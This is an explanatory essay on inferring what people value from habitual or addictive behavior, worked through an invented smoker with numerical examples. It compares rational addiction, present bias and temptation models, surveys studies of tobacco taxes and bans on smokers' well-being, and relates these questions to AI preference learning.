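# Choosing an observation model to infer values from compulsive and habitual behavior

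## Inferring what a person values from behavior they say they do not want

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what people value from what they do. Economists use it to estimate how people weigh work against leisure, and AI researchers use it to build software that does what its users want. The inference often seems easy, since someone who buys the same bread every week probably likes it. It is much harder when people keep doing something they say they want to stop.

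Dana, an invented smoker, smoked on 90 of 100 evenings. She says she wants to stop, and she has tried twice. An observer, perhaps her doctor, a relative or the designer of a health app, must infer what she values. Her smoking suggests that she values the evening cigarette, but what she says suggests that she values being rid of it.

Many real smokers are in her position. The CDC, the US public health agency, reports that 67.7% of American adults who smoked in 2022 said they wanted to quit. ODPHP, the federal office that tracks national health targets, reports that in 2024, 54.9% of adult smokers had tried to quit within the past year, and the share who succeeded was 11.4%.

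### Observation models and Bayes' rule

Dana's record lists her evenings and cigarettes, but not how much she values each outcome. That value is a latent utility, which the observer cannot see and has to infer. This requires an observation model, which is an assumption about how a person's wants, beliefs and limitations produce their observed behavior.

In an AI Alignment Forum post on the pitfalls of inferring values from behavior, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks from home to a cafe that has already closed. An observer who assumes the walker knew the opening hours will conclude that the walker wanted exercise, while an observer who allows for a mistaken belief will conclude that the walker wanted a drink. The two observers saw the same walk and disagree only about the observation model. Zhu (2026), in *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, makes the same distinction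 more formally, between the utility that matters for a person's welfare and the decision rule the person follows. The rule can select actions that lower that utility.

Bayes' rule is the standard way to reason backward from behavior to its explanation. The observer begins with a prior, which is how plausible each explanation is before any behavior comes in. The likelihood is how probable the observed behavior would be if a given explanation were true, and the observation model supplies it. The posterior is how plausible the explanation is once the observer has taken the behavior into account:

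P(explanation | behavior) = P(behavior | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(behavior)

The left side is the posterior, and the top of the fraction is the likelihood times the prior. The bottom is the same for every explanation, so it cancels when the observer compares two of them. An "explanation" can be a particular value that Dana places on smoking, or a whole theory of why she smokes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that applies the rule to preferences, false beliefs and biases at once.

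### From values to choices

People do not pick the better option every time, so an observation model needs some room for error. The usual device is softmax choice, a rule by which better options are chosen more often but not always. With two options and a noise parameter of 1, the rule takes a simple form:

ln(chance of smoking / chance of not smoking) = value of smoking − value of not smoking

If the two options are equally good, the person picks each half the time. If one is better by 1 unit, the person picks it about 73% of the time. Dana smoked on 90 evenings and did not on 10, so the odds are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is about 2.2. Smoking therefore comes out about 2.2 units ahead on whatever she weighs up in the evening.

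AI researchers call the rule Boltzmann rationality and rely on it heavily. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, describe it as the typical way to link people's values to their choices when developers train chatbots on human comparisons of answers. But *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which counts it among the three most common models in its field, calls the true relationship between preferences and behavior much more complex than any of them.

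The rest of Dana's arithmetic needs only a few numbers, all of them illustrative.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Evenings on which Dana smoked | 90 of 100 |
| Log odds of smoking | ln 9 = 2.2 |
| Immediate benefit of smoking | v, unknown |
| Delayed cost of smoking | 10, known |
| Noise parameter | 1 |

The benefit, v, and the delayed harm are both measured against an evening without a cigarette. Dana and the observer know the harm equally well, but the observer has to infer v. If Dana weighs the delayed harm in full when she decides, then v − 10 = 2.2, so v = 12.2, and the benefit to her is greater than the harm.

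A hundred evenings strongly support this conclusion only if the cost counts in full. On that assumption, and if each evening is a separate choice, her record is about ten quadrillion times as probable with a v of 12.2 as with a v of 10, the value at which she would be indifferent. Almost no prior could outweigh that ratio. But the record alone cannot show that the cost counts in full, as later proofs about what behavior leaves undetermined make precise.

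### Values spread over time

The assumption matters because the benefit of a cigarette comes now and the harm comes later. Most people give less weight to later outcomes, which economists call discounting. In exponential discounting, the standard version, the weight shrinks by the same proportion with each year of delay. A person who takes off 10% a year treats a $100 tax refund due in one year like $90 today, and one due in two years like $81. This person is impatient but consistent. If they prefer the larger, later of two refunds when both are far off, they still prefer it when the smaller one falls due. Dana's cost of 10 already includes any exponential discounting.

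Present bias means giving extra weight to whatever happens now, so that people drop plans they made in advance when the moment comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) give an example in *Doing It Now or Later*. Asked on February 1, nearly everyone would rather do seven hours of unpleasant work on April 1 than eight hours on April 15, but when April 1 comes, most people are inclined to put the work off. They model this with a single weight, β, between 0 and 1, which multiplies everything that is not happening now. If β is 0.8, then in February, when both dates are in the future, the seven hours count as 5.6 and the eight as 6.4, so the person prefers the earlier date. On April 1 the seven hours count in full while the eight still count as 6.4, so the person waits.

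For Dana, the benefit of smoking is immediate and the cost is not, so her evening choice turns on v − 10β. Her record fixes that sum at 2.2:

v = 2.2 + 10β

With β = 1 there is no present bias, and v is 12.2 as before. With any β below about 0.78, v is below 10, so smoking leaves her worse off overall. In either case, the formula predicts that she smokes on 90 evenings in 100.

An observer who calls the cigarette a loss in that case is counting its delayed harm in full, rather than at the reduced weight Dana gives it in the evening. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the "long-run perspective", meaning what a fully informed person would wish now about their own future behavior. They defend it as the natural perspective in most situations, but concede that comparing welfare is a problem in principle when a person's preferences disagree at different times. Zhu says more firmly that no measurement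 of any kind can select the standard for judging whether a person is better or worse off. An observer who takes the long-run perspective is therefore adding a value judgment to the calculation, though a widely shared one.

People with the same present bias can behave differently depending on whether they foresee it (sophisticated) or not (naive). Suppose a sophisticated person and a naive one both resolve at night to get up at six for a run, and both will want to stay in bed when the time comes. The sophisticated one expects this and puts the alarm across the room, while the naive one leaves it within reach. O'Donoghue and Rabin think most people have elements of both. The use of alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs suggests some foresight, but a smoker who lacks the willpower to quit today and predicts having it tomorrow shows too little.

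Dana could easily be that smoker. A later paper, *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002), shows how a naive person can repeatedly put off quitting, even when quitting is well worth it, because quitting soon always looks better than quitting now. On this account, Dana sincerely wants to stop every time she says so.

### Why random error does not explain the gap

If Dana prefers not to smoke, softmax noise cannot explain how often she does. The noise pulls choices toward an even split but never past it, so a person who prefers not to smoke and errs only at random will smoke on fewer than half of all evenings in the long run. Dana smokes on 90 of 100 evenings. Her errors, if they are errors, consistently run in the same direction, and an observer whose model allows only random error must interpret them as preferences.

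Steinhardt and Evans simulated how this goes wrong. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A fully rational Alice would do it on the first day or never. The simulated Alice waits until the last day. After she had waited six days, a model that allowed only for random error assigned high probability to the task mattering less to her than the effort of doing it. When she did the work after all, the estimate jumped back to about where it had started, because that model could explain the whole sequence only by a large amount of random error. A second model, which allowed for a form of present bias, never assigned high probability to her not caring about the task.

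A model can predict a person's behavior well and still be wrong about what they value. Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly but gets their values wrong. Evans and colleagues make the same point with a smoker much like Dana, who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

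One solution is to give suspect choices less weight. Horter and colleagues do this in chatbot training by using a second AI model to estimate how likely each human judgment is to reflect a cognitive bias. Chatbots trained this way preferred biased answers less often, but the test questions had a known correct or least biased answer. There is no such answer for Dana's evenings, so an observer who discounts the 90 evenings with a cigarette as biased is already assuming what she wants.

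The other fix is to include the systematic tendencies in the observation model and estimate them along with the values. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this for AI systems playing economic games. They fit a discount rate, a tendency to repeat the previous action and a rate of random lapses, all of which might otherwise be mistaken for preferences. Their joint model predicted unseen choices better than a model of optimal planning did.

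The observer must still decide which tendencies to include. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019) argues that assuming one particular model of human error can lead to arbitrarily bad results if the model is wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), however, reports that small mistakes in the model of the person did not produce large mistakes in the inferred values, either in simulations or with data from real people. Dana's numbers are consistent with both findings. An error of 0.1 in β changes v by only 1, but the theories of addiction differ by much more than a small error in β, and what an observer should do for Dana depends on whether her v is above or below 10.

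### The candidate explanations and the two errors

Some warning signs tell an observer when to distrust the plain reading of a choice. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, name five conditions that make it likelier that people's choices depart from their actual interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, marketing by third parties, and choices whose effects are spread over time. The last plainly applies to a cigarette. But a warning sign does not explain the behavior, and for that the observer has several kinds of theory to choose from:

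- On the theory of rational addiction, Dana is carrying out a consistent plan that maximizes her utility over time, and she foresees how smoking now raises her smoking later.
- On theories of present bias or temptation, she values stopping more than smoking, but the immediate pull of the cigarette outweighs the later cost whenever she has to choose.
- On cue-based theories, a sight, place or mood linked to past smoking sets off the next cigarette, whatever she prefers.
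- On habit theories, long repetition in the same evening setting drives the behavior, and the current value of the cigarette to her has little to do with it.

An observer who picks the wrong theory can harm Dana in two ways. One is by wrongly endorsing a choice, which means serving a choice she does not value. If v is below 10, anyone who makes her evening cigarette easier to get because they believe she wants it adds a loss of 10 − v each time she smokes. Peysakhovich (2018) produced this error in a simulation in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*. His simulated dieter had an automatic system that liked donuts and a deliberate system that ranked a donut below having nothing at all. The dieter took the donut when it was close by, and an algorithm that assumed a rational actor inferred a liking for donuts, even though it had plenty of data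 and the true discount rates. An assistant relying on that inference would offer the dieter more donuts. This is an error only if the deliberate system holds the dieter's real goals, as Peysakhovich assumes.

Wrongly overriding a person means obstructing a choice they do value. If v is 12.2 and the delayed cost counts in full, a relative who hides Dana's cigarettes leaves her 2.2 worse off every evening she goes without. Dana may have said she wanted to quit only because people expect smokers to say so. An observer who always goes by her recorded behavior will never wrongly override her, but will wrongly endorse her smoking if v is below 10. An observer who always goes by what she says risks wrongly overriding her instead.

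## Rational addiction and the unhappy smoker who may be choosing well

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that someone who says she wants to stop smoking but keeps smoking every day may be a careful planner. They claimed that addictions, even strong ones, are usually rational, in the sense that the addict looks ahead and keeps to a consistent plan, which may well include habits that damage her health. Leicester and Levell (2016), in *Anti-Smoking Policies and Smoker Well-Being*, call this the workhorse economic model of smoking, and most of the rival theories began as changes to it.

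### How the model works

A person's utility at any moment is u(y, c, S). Here c is how much she smokes, y is everything else she consumes, and S is her consumption stock, the accumulated effect of her past smoking. Smoking adds to the stock, and the stock fades over time:

change in S = c − δS

The fading rate, δ, is the share of the stock that disappears in each period. If δ is 0.5 a year, someone who stops smoking today will have half her current stock left in a year. Becker and Murphy also allow for spending that makes the stock fade faster, but they leave it out of most of their argument.

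The smoker plans all her future smoking to maximize her total utility. She discounts later years exponentially, so the passing of time alone never gives her a reason to drop the plan.

A rational smoker weighs the pleasure of a cigarette against its full price, which is the market price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later by adding to her stock of past smoking. The future harm can be much the larger part. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) cites an estimate of over $35 a pack for the harm smokers do themselves through earlier death alone.

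Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to something if using more of it now makes her use more of it later. A larger stock pushes her in two directions. It makes the next cigarette more rewarding, which is the craving. But it also raises the full price, because further damage hurts more when there is already a lot of it. Past smoking raises present smoking only if the craving grows faster than the full price, and for a simple form of the utility function that happens when

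(σ + 2δ) × a > b

where σ is her discount rate, a is how much the stock adds to the reward from another cigarette, and b is how quickly the damage worsens as the stock grows. Suppose a is 2, b is 1 and δ is 0.1. With a discount rate of 0.1 the left side is 0.6, so this person will not become addicted. With a discount rate of 0.4 it is 1.2, and she can. Impatient people are therefore more prone to harmful addictions, and so are people whose stock fades quickly, since in both cases the future damage weighs less in the full price.

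Two well-known features of addiction follow from this. Reinforcement means smoking more now leads to smoking more later, which is close to the definition of addiction. Tolerance means the same amount of smoking satisfies less after years of heavy use. The two are compatible, because a smoker can enjoy smoking less and still want it more. Suppose a smoker's evening was once worth 50 without a cigarette and 53 with one, and after ten years it is worth 35 without and 45 with. She wants the cigarette more because it now adds 10 instead of 3, but her evenings with one are worse than her evenings without one used to be.

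### Unstable habits and sudden quitting

A steady state is a level of smoking that exactly replaces the stock that fades. Becker and Murphy's account of strong addiction depends on unstable steady states, where a small change in either direction grows. Using round and rather exaggerated numbers, suppose that half the stock fades each year and that the smoker's best plan is to smoke an amount equal to her stock minus 5. At a stock of 10, she smokes 5 and loses 5, so her stock stays the same. At a stock of 12, she smokes 7 and loses 6, so she starts the next year at 13 and smokes 8. At a stock of 8, she smokes 3 and loses 4, and by the fourth year she has stopped.

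This would explain why few people smoke just a little. Consumption moves away from the unstable point, either to zero or to a high level where it settles. It would also explain how a temporary event, such as peer pressure on teenagers or the stress of fighting in Vietnam (both Becker and Murphy's examples), can cause a lasting addiction. The event raises smoking or drug use for a while, and by the time it ends, the stock may have risen past the unstable point, below which it would have fallen back to zero. Becker and Murphy acknowledge that most of the veterans who used drugs stopped after coming home.

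In the strongest addictions, no moderate level of consumption is stable. Smoking heavily now is worth more to the smoker if she is going to smoke heavily next year, and less if she is about to give up. The best plan is therefore to smoke a lot if she is just above some threshold and to stop at once if she is just below it. The model requires a rational addict who decides to quit to go cold turkey, because she accepts a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain, though people often take sudden quitting as a sign of a will too weak for moderation.

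### What the model attributes to Dana

In Dana's illustrative numbers, the delayed cost of 10 is the future part of the full price. If Dana is a rational addict, she counts that cost in full, so v is 12.2 and smoking is worth 2.2 an evening to her.

That figure compares an evening with a cigarette to an evening without one for Dana as she is now, with the stock she has built up. It does not compare her life with that of someone who never smoked, so an observer can accept the model without concluding that smoking has been good for her.

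Her two failed attempts to quit fit the model too. Becker and Murphy describe an addict who puts off quitting while she looks for a way to make it less painful. She tries a clinic, then chewing gum, then jogging, and all of them may fail. Becker and Murphy expect many failures if she does not know which method suits her and the short-term loss from quitting is large.

The economist Gordon Winston objected in 1980 that an earlier version of the theory portrayed addicts as happy, when real addicts are often discontented and depressed. Becker and Murphy reply that a person can maximize utility and still have little of it. A death or a divorce can lower a person's utility while making smoking more valuable to her. They argue that people often become addicted because they are unhappy, and that "they would be even more unhappy" if someone stopped them.

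The reply can account for one kind of evidence. In Gruber and Mullainathan's American data, 15% of smokers described themselves as not too happy, compared with 9% of non-smokers. Smoking could have caused that gap, but the same gap would appear if unhappy people were more likely to smoke.

### Harm, regret and error

People who argue about smoking often conflate three claims: that the habit harms the smoker, that she would be better off if she had never started, and that she is making a mistake by continuing. An example with an invented smoker other than Dana distinguishes them. Continuing gives her 60 units of utility a year. Quitting gives her 40 in the first year, because withdrawal is unpleasant, and 65 in each later year. If she had never started, she would have 70 a year.

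| | First year | Each later year | Total, discount factor 0.75 | Total, discount factor 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 60 | 60 | 240 | 600 |
| Quit now | 40 | 65 | 235 | 625 |
| Never started | 70 | 70 | 280 | 700 |

The discount factor, d, is the weight she gives each year relative to the year before. A steady 60 a year is worth 60 / (1 − d), which is 240 when d is 0.75. Quitting is worth 40 + 65d / (1 − d), which is 235 for the same d.

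Smoking harms her whatever her discount factor, because she gets 60 a year and would have got 70 if she had never started. But now she can only continue or quit. Continuing is better by 5 if her discount factor is 0.75, quitting is better by 25 if it is 0.9, and the two are equal at 0.8. So a smoker with a discount factor of 0.75 can truthfully say that cigarettes have hurt her, that she wishes she had never started, and that in two years she would be glad to have quit, and still be right, by her own preferences, to smoke the next one.

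Her decision to start need not have been foolish either. The early years may have been better than 70, or a bad period may have made smoking worth both the money and the later harm for a time. In later versions of the theory, beginners can also misjudge how easily they will become addicted.

An observer might reply that a discount factor of 0.75 is itself the mistake. Becker and Murphy admit that theirs is a "weak concept of rationality", one that permits someone to ignore the future almost entirely, and they ask whether such a person deserves to be called rational. They answer in part that a short life expectancy has much the same effect as impatience. In the example, a smoker who does not discount at all but has four years to live does better to continue, getting 240 rather than the 235 she would get from quitting. With ten years to live, she does better to quit, getting 625 rather than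 600. This is a good defense of a dying man who keeps smoking, but it does little to defend a healthy smoker of thirty. In her case, how much the future ought to count is a value judgment that the model leaves open.

The example also shows that the simplest version of the theory, with numbers that stay the same each year, cannot accommodate a smoker who sincerely plans to quit next year. At a factor of 0.75, smoking for one more year and then quitting is worth 60 + 0.75 × 235, or about 236, which is less than the 240 from never quitting. At 0.9, waiting a year is worth 622.5, less than the 625 from quitting today. A defender of the theory has to say that people who announce such plans expect something to change, such as a calmer year at work or a better method.

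### Do smokers feel worse when smoking gets harder?

Surveys can partly test the claim that addicts would be unhappier if someone stopped them. Taxes and smoking bans make smoking more expensive or less convenient, though they don't stop anyone outright. Other things equal, this cannot make a rational addict better off because, as Gruber and Mullainathan point out, she could have smoked less before the tax if that were better for her. A smoker who knows she has present bias may gain, because the tax helps her cut down when she could not do so alone.

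Gruber and Mullainathan looked for the difference in surveys of 36,421 Americans between 1973 and 1998 and 100,663 Canadians between 1985 and 1998 about their happiness. Comparing smokers directly with non-smokers would mislead, because a tax changes who smokes. If the happier smokers quit, those who remain will look less happy even if nobody's mood has changed. So they predicted each person's chance of smoking from age, sex, education, income and other characteristics, then tested whether people with a high predicted chance became happier, relative to people with a low one, when their state or province raised its cigarette tax.

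Each extra cent of tax lowered the share of predicted smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and 0.048 in Canada. At the American rate, a 50-cent tax would close the gap in unhappiness between predicted smokers and everyone else. It would also reduce a predicted smoker's unhappiness by as much as moving from the bottom quarter of incomes to the top. Gruber and Mullainathan call the effects surprisingly large. One reason for caution is that the estimates describe someone whose predicted chance of smoking is 100%. The average predicted chance in the American sample was 46% for actual smokers and 30% for non-smokers, so the estimates extrapolate a long way from the people in the data.

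The 60/40/65 example also shows that the timing of a survey matters. Suppose a tax pushes the smoker with a discount factor of 0.75 into quitting. She is worse off by her own reckoning, since she values quitting at 235 and continuing to smoke at 240. But researchers who survey her two years later will find her at 65, up from 60, and will record the tax as having made her happier. They would see the loss only if they surveyed her in the first year, when she is at 40.

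Gruber and Mullainathan therefore looked at changes from one Canadian survey to the next. Among the quarter of people most likely to smoke, unhappiness still fell by 0.044 percentage points for each one-cent rise in tax. It barely changed among the quarter least likely to smoke. That favors present bias over rational addiction, though not decisively. The surveys were at least a year apart, and Gruber and Mullainathan concede that a rational smoker could have got through the painful part in that time.

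Leicester and Levell could identify smokers better because they followed the same people over time. Their British panel ran from 1991 to 2008 and recorded smoking and answers to twelve questions about mood and stress, which they turned into a well-being score from 0 to 36. They compared about 9,700 people by whether they had smoked in 1991, before most of the tax increases. A £1 rise in the tax on a pack raised the smokers' score by about 0.14 relative to the non-smokers'. This effect is very small, since scores in the sample had a standard deviation of 5.3.

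One of the twelve questions, on whether people have lately felt happier than usual, is relevant to the timing problem. A rational addict who quits because of a tax should feel worse than usual during withdrawal. But in most of Leicester and Levell's comparisons, likely smokers were slightly more inclined to report feeling happier than usual after a tax rise. Among people who smoked at any time during the study, the increase was just under one percentage point per £1.

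But smokers can gain relative to non-smokers without becoming better off. In the comparison based on smoking in 1991, a £1 tax rise was associated with a fall of almost 1 point in the non-smokers' score. That estimate is imprecise, but it is several times larger than the smokers' relative advantage. Odermatt and Stutzer (2015), in *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, made the same criticism of an earlier version of the British study and concluded that the net effect on smokers was ambiguous. This criticism does not undermine Gruber and Mullainathan's American result, because the tax had only a small estimated effect on people with no predicted chance of smoking.

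Odermatt and Stutzer's own study is the largest of the three, and its price results point in the opposite direction. They used 629,930 survey responses from 40 European countries and regions between 1990 and 2011, with life satisfaction measured on a four-point scale. They also used a predicted chance of smoking, but they reported the net effect on smokers as well as the difference from non-smokers. A 50% rise in cigarette prices lowered the life satisfaction of likely smokers by 0.09 points. Among the quarter of people most likely to smoke, a comparison that requires less extrapolation, the fall was 0.04 points and could have been due to chance.

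When they reran the analysis with methods closer to Gruber and Mullainathan's, they still found no benefit to smokers from higher taxes. They suggest that the North American study may have picked up the effect of smoking bans introduced alongside the taxes, or that smokers there face more stigma and so gain more from cutting down. They admit that both explanations are guesses. They also cite a 2013 study by Abel Brodeur, who found no difference between American smokers and non-smokers in how taxes affected their life satisfaction.

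The results on bans matter more for Dana, because Odermatt and Stutzer separated out the people most like her. About 30% of the smokers in their data had tried to quit in the past year and failed. When a country banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars, the life satisfaction of people likely to be in this group rose by 0.05 to 0.09 points. The lower figure comes from a version of the analysis that allowed each group its own trend over time, and in that version the gain could be due to chance. Higher prices hurt this group about as much as they hurt other smokers.

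A rational addict has no obvious reason to welcome a ban on smoking in bars, since she was already free not to smoke there. She might like the cleaner air, but non-smokers would like it too, and their satisfaction did not rise.

Leicester and Levell found no such benefit when Scotland banned smoking in public places in March 2006, about a year before England and Wales did. Scottish smokers' well-being did not change detectably compared with that of smokers in England and Wales. The two findings are compatible. The British comparison covered all smokers, so a gain confined to those who had failed to quit could easily be too small to detect in the average.

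These studies give Becker and Murphy's claim some support on prices in Europe but count against it on taxes in North America. For failed quitters, the evidence on bans also counts against it, though less firmly. The European price result also fits some cue-based and temptation models, in which a higher price makes smokers poorer without weakening the urge to smoke. An observer therefore cannot infer from this evidence whether Dana would be better or worse off without her evening cigarette.

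### Objections to the method

Other critics think the theory was never a serious description of anyone. In a message that Gelman (2009) published on his blog, the economist Ole Rogeberg complains that the theory has people smoking or injecting heroin at increasing rates because they planned their future consumption and found this path best. His article, *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), calls rational addiction theories empirically unfalsifiable and says they rest on "wildly inaccurate assumptions". He objects especially to economists who use them to judge whether people are better or worse off.

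Becker and Murphy offered evidence that smokers look ahead. The US Surgeon General first reported on the dangers of smoking in 1964, and by 1975 the new information had reduced cigarette consumption per person by an estimated 34%. Over the same period, smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third, although the harm lay decades away and young people have a reputation for impatience. These declines suggest that smokers consider the future, but they don't show that smokers follow a consistent plan. If Dana's β were 0.7, news that doubled the delayed harm would raise the amount she weighs in the evening from 7 to 14, and she too would smoke less. Tests of whether smokers react to future price rises have the same limitation.

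Nordberg and Røgeberg (2005) later argued in *A defence of absurd theories in economics* that a theory with false assumptions can still be a convenient way to bundle facts together, as long as economists use it only to draw out what those facts imply. By that standard, someone could use rational addiction to forecast how much Dana will smoke if the price goes up. But a critic who thinks Dana's plan is a fiction has no reason to accept the figure of 12.2 as the benefit she gets from a cigarette.

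Becker and Murphy associate a different criticism with Winston, Jon Elster, Thomas Schelling and others, who replace the single planner with two or more sets of preferences that compete for control. On this view, a person acting on one set joins Alcoholics Anonymous or signs up for a course to stop smoking in order to weaken the other. Becker and Murphy answer that one set of stable preferences is enough, because their planner could also take the course if it made quitting less painful. But they cannot easily explain a smoker who pays to make smoking worse for herself without making quitting any easier, since a person who sticks to her plans has no reason to do that.

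Dana's statement that she wants to stop still needs explaining. Becker and Murphy think such statements are no different from single people saying they want to marry but cannot, or disorganized people saying they want to be better organized. On their reading, the speaker means that she will change when she finds a way to raise the long-term benefits far enough above the short-term costs. Dana would then like to be a former smoker but not want to go through quitting.

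The comparison has some merit, because people often say they want something when they mean they would want it if they had to give up less to get it. But someone who wants to marry needs another person to agree, while Dana could go without a cigarette tonight without anyone's agreement. The disorganized person is a closer match, but whether he is choosing his mess or failing to tidy it up is as open a question as the one about Dana.

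## Models with present bias or temptation

In the morning Dana can sincerely plan to go without a cigarette, and in the evening she can sincerely want one, if the weight she gives to the later harm changes in between. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, added this possibility to the theory of rational addiction. They kept Becker and Murphy's account of what a smoker enjoys and suffers, including the role of the consumption stock, and changed only how she discounts the future. In their 2000 working paper they called this "only one change, albeit a major one".

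### One change to the discounting

A smoker who discounts exponentially adds up her utility like this, where U₀ is her utility now and U₁, U₂ and so on are her utilities in later periods:

U₀ + δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …

Gruber and Köszegi's smoker adds it up like this:

U₀ + β(δU₁ + δ²U₂ + …)

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor, although Becker and Murphy use the same letter for the rate at which the stock fades. The new term, β, is the weight for present bias.

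Suppose Dana's β is 0.6. Her record implies that v − 10β = 2.2, so v is 8.2. In the morning, the evening's pleasure and the later harm are both in the future, so β discounts both, and the cigarette is worth 0.6 × (8.2 − 10), or about −1.1. She plans not to smoke. By evening, the pleasure counts in full but the harm still counts as only 6, so the cigarette is worth 2.2 and she drops the plan. If she could commit each morning to that evening's choice, with the same amount of noise, she would smoke on about 25 evenings in 100 instead of 90.

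The long-run standard counts both the pleasure and the harm in full. By that standard each cigarette is worth 8.2 − 10 = −1.8 to her. Other values of β give other answers, all from the same 90 evenings:

| β | Inferred benefit, v | Long-run value of an evening's smoking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | +2.2 |
| 0.9 | 11.2 | +1.2 |
| 0.78 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 0.67 | 8.9 | −1.1 |
| 0.6 | 8.2 | −1.8 |
| 0.5 | 7.2 | −2.8 |

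The sign changes at β = 0.78. The observer doesn't know v and has to revise it with every change in β, so it would be a mistake to hold v at 8.2 and solve for the β that would leave her indifferent in the evening, which gives 0.82.

Present bias does not by itself make Dana's smoking a mistake. At a β of 0.9, she smokes more than she planned to but still gains from it. Published values of β include some at which she would gain and others at which she would lose. Gruber and Köszegi use 0.9 for month-long periods, which they consider a modest bias, and cite work that uses 0.6. They also warn that the formula is a theoretical device and that choosing the length of a period is a serious difficulty, so we can't simply apply a monthly β to Dana's evenings.

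The smoker in Gruber and Köszegi's model still looks ahead, and she cuts down when a government announces a future tax rise, as a rational addict would. Gruber and Köszegi could not distinguish their model from the rational addiction model with their data.

### What the smoker expects of herself

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare naive and sophisticated people in a model where a person either smokes or abstains each day. Suppose smoking yesterday lowers someone's utility today by 3 whatever she does, and by another 9 if she abstains today, because of withdrawal. Both losses end after one day of abstinence. With a β of 0.5 and a δ of 0.9, she weights tomorrow's losses at 0.45 of their size.

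For example, suppose an addicted smoker gets a pleasure of 1 from each cigarette. Quitting today gives her a disutility of 12. Smoking today and quitting tomorrow gives her a disutility of 2 today and 12 tomorrow, but she weights tomorrow's disutility at 0.45, so the total feels like 2 + 5.4 = 7.4. If she is naive, she smokes today and plans to quit tomorrow. She faces the same choice the next day, so she keeps postponing and never quits.

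A sophisticated smoker knows that she will not quit tomorrow, even if she plans to. Her real alternative to quitting today is to go on smoking, which means a loss of 2 today and 2 on every later day. That feels like a loss of 11, slightly less than the 12 she would lose by quitting today, so she keeps smoking like the naive smoker, but makes no plan to stop. If quitting meant a loss of 10 instead of 12, she would not put it off forever, while the naive smoker still would. In *Smoking Cessation*, a model of planned and actual quitting, smokers repeatedly raise the age at which they intend to stop, although another effect leads them to plan to stop earlier.

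Foresight can also make a person smoke more. Suppose someone who isn't hooked gets a pleasure of 1.5 from each day's cigarette. If she is naive, she expects to abstain from tomorrow on, so smoking today would make tomorrow worse by the full 12. She discounts that to 5.4, which still outweighs the pleasure, so she never starts. If she is sophisticated, she expects to smoke tomorrow anyway, so smoking today would make tomorrow worse by only 3. She discounts that to 1.35, which is less than the pleasure, so she smokes today and every day after. A smoker reasons the same way when she lights up three days into an attempt to quit because she is sure she will relapse by the weekend. O'Donoghue and Rabin call this the pessimism effect.

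Suppose instead that the pleasure is 8 on the first day, say at a party, and 1 on every later day, with everything else unchanged. The naive person smokes, because 8 is more than 5.4 and she plans to stop the next day. She then keeps smoking, always planning to quit soon. The sophisticated person sees that one cigarette will lead to a lifetime of them, with harm that counts as 9, so she refuses it to keep herself from smoking later. This is called the incentive effect.

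O'Donoghue and Rabin consider the second case more realistic because temptation is usually strongest in youth or during a bad period and then fades. They conclude that present bias is a plausible source of severely harmful addiction only when people are at least partly unaware of it. In their earlier paper on procrastination, foresight also has mixed effects. It makes people less likely to put off things with immediate costs, but more likely to do things with immediate rewards too soon.

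Chaloupka, Levy and White (2019), in *Estimating Biases in Smoking Cessation*, tried to measure both smokers' present bias and how well they foresee it. They followed 397 American smokers for 12 weeks, asked what future rewards for not smoking would be worth to them, and compared the answers with how often the smokers then abstained. The smokers overestimated their chance of abstaining by nearly 40 percentage points. Their average β was 0.67, but they behaved as if they believed it was 0.85.

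If those were Dana's numbers, v would be 8.9. She would expect her evening choice to depend on the difference 8.9 − 8.5 = 0.4, so she would expect to smoke on about 60 evenings in 100, but she would actually smoke on 90. Some of the gap that Chaloupka and colleagues found could be ordinary optimism about cravings, which might appear in their model as naivety about β.

### When resisting has a cost

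Under the long-run standard, an evening when Dana resists a craving is as good as one when she never thinks of smoking. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) count the effort of resisting as a loss. Their example is a woman who prefers a vegetarian lunch when she thinks about it in the morning but craves a hamburger at noon. She can go to a vegetarian restaurant, or go to one that serves both and resist the hamburger. She eats the same meal either way, but the second option requires self-control.

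They therefore have people rank menus as well as meals:

value of a menu = highest (u + t) on the menu − highest t on the menu

Here u is how good an option is when it is the only one available, and t is how tempting it is. The person picks the option with the highest u + t. If that is also the most tempting option, her utility is its u. If she resists the most tempting option, her utility is the chosen option's u minus the difference in t between the two, and this reduction is the disutility of self-control. An extra option can therefore make her worse off even if she never chooses it, whereas in standard theory it can do no harm because she can ignore it.

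Suppose u and t are both 0 for an evening without a cigarette, and u is −1.8 for smoking, to match the long-run value when β is 0.6. Then t for smoking must be 4, since Dana's record fixes u + t at 2.2. Her evening is worth 0 if there are no cigarettes in the house, −1.8 if there is a pack and she smokes, and −4 if there is a pack and she resists.

| Model | No cigarettes in the house | Has a pack, smokes | Has a pack, resists |
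|---|---|---|---|
| Rational addiction | 0 | +2.2 | 0 |
| Present bias, β = 0.6, long-run standard | 0 | −1.8 | 0 |
| Temptation, u = −1.8 | 0 | −1.8 | −4.0 |

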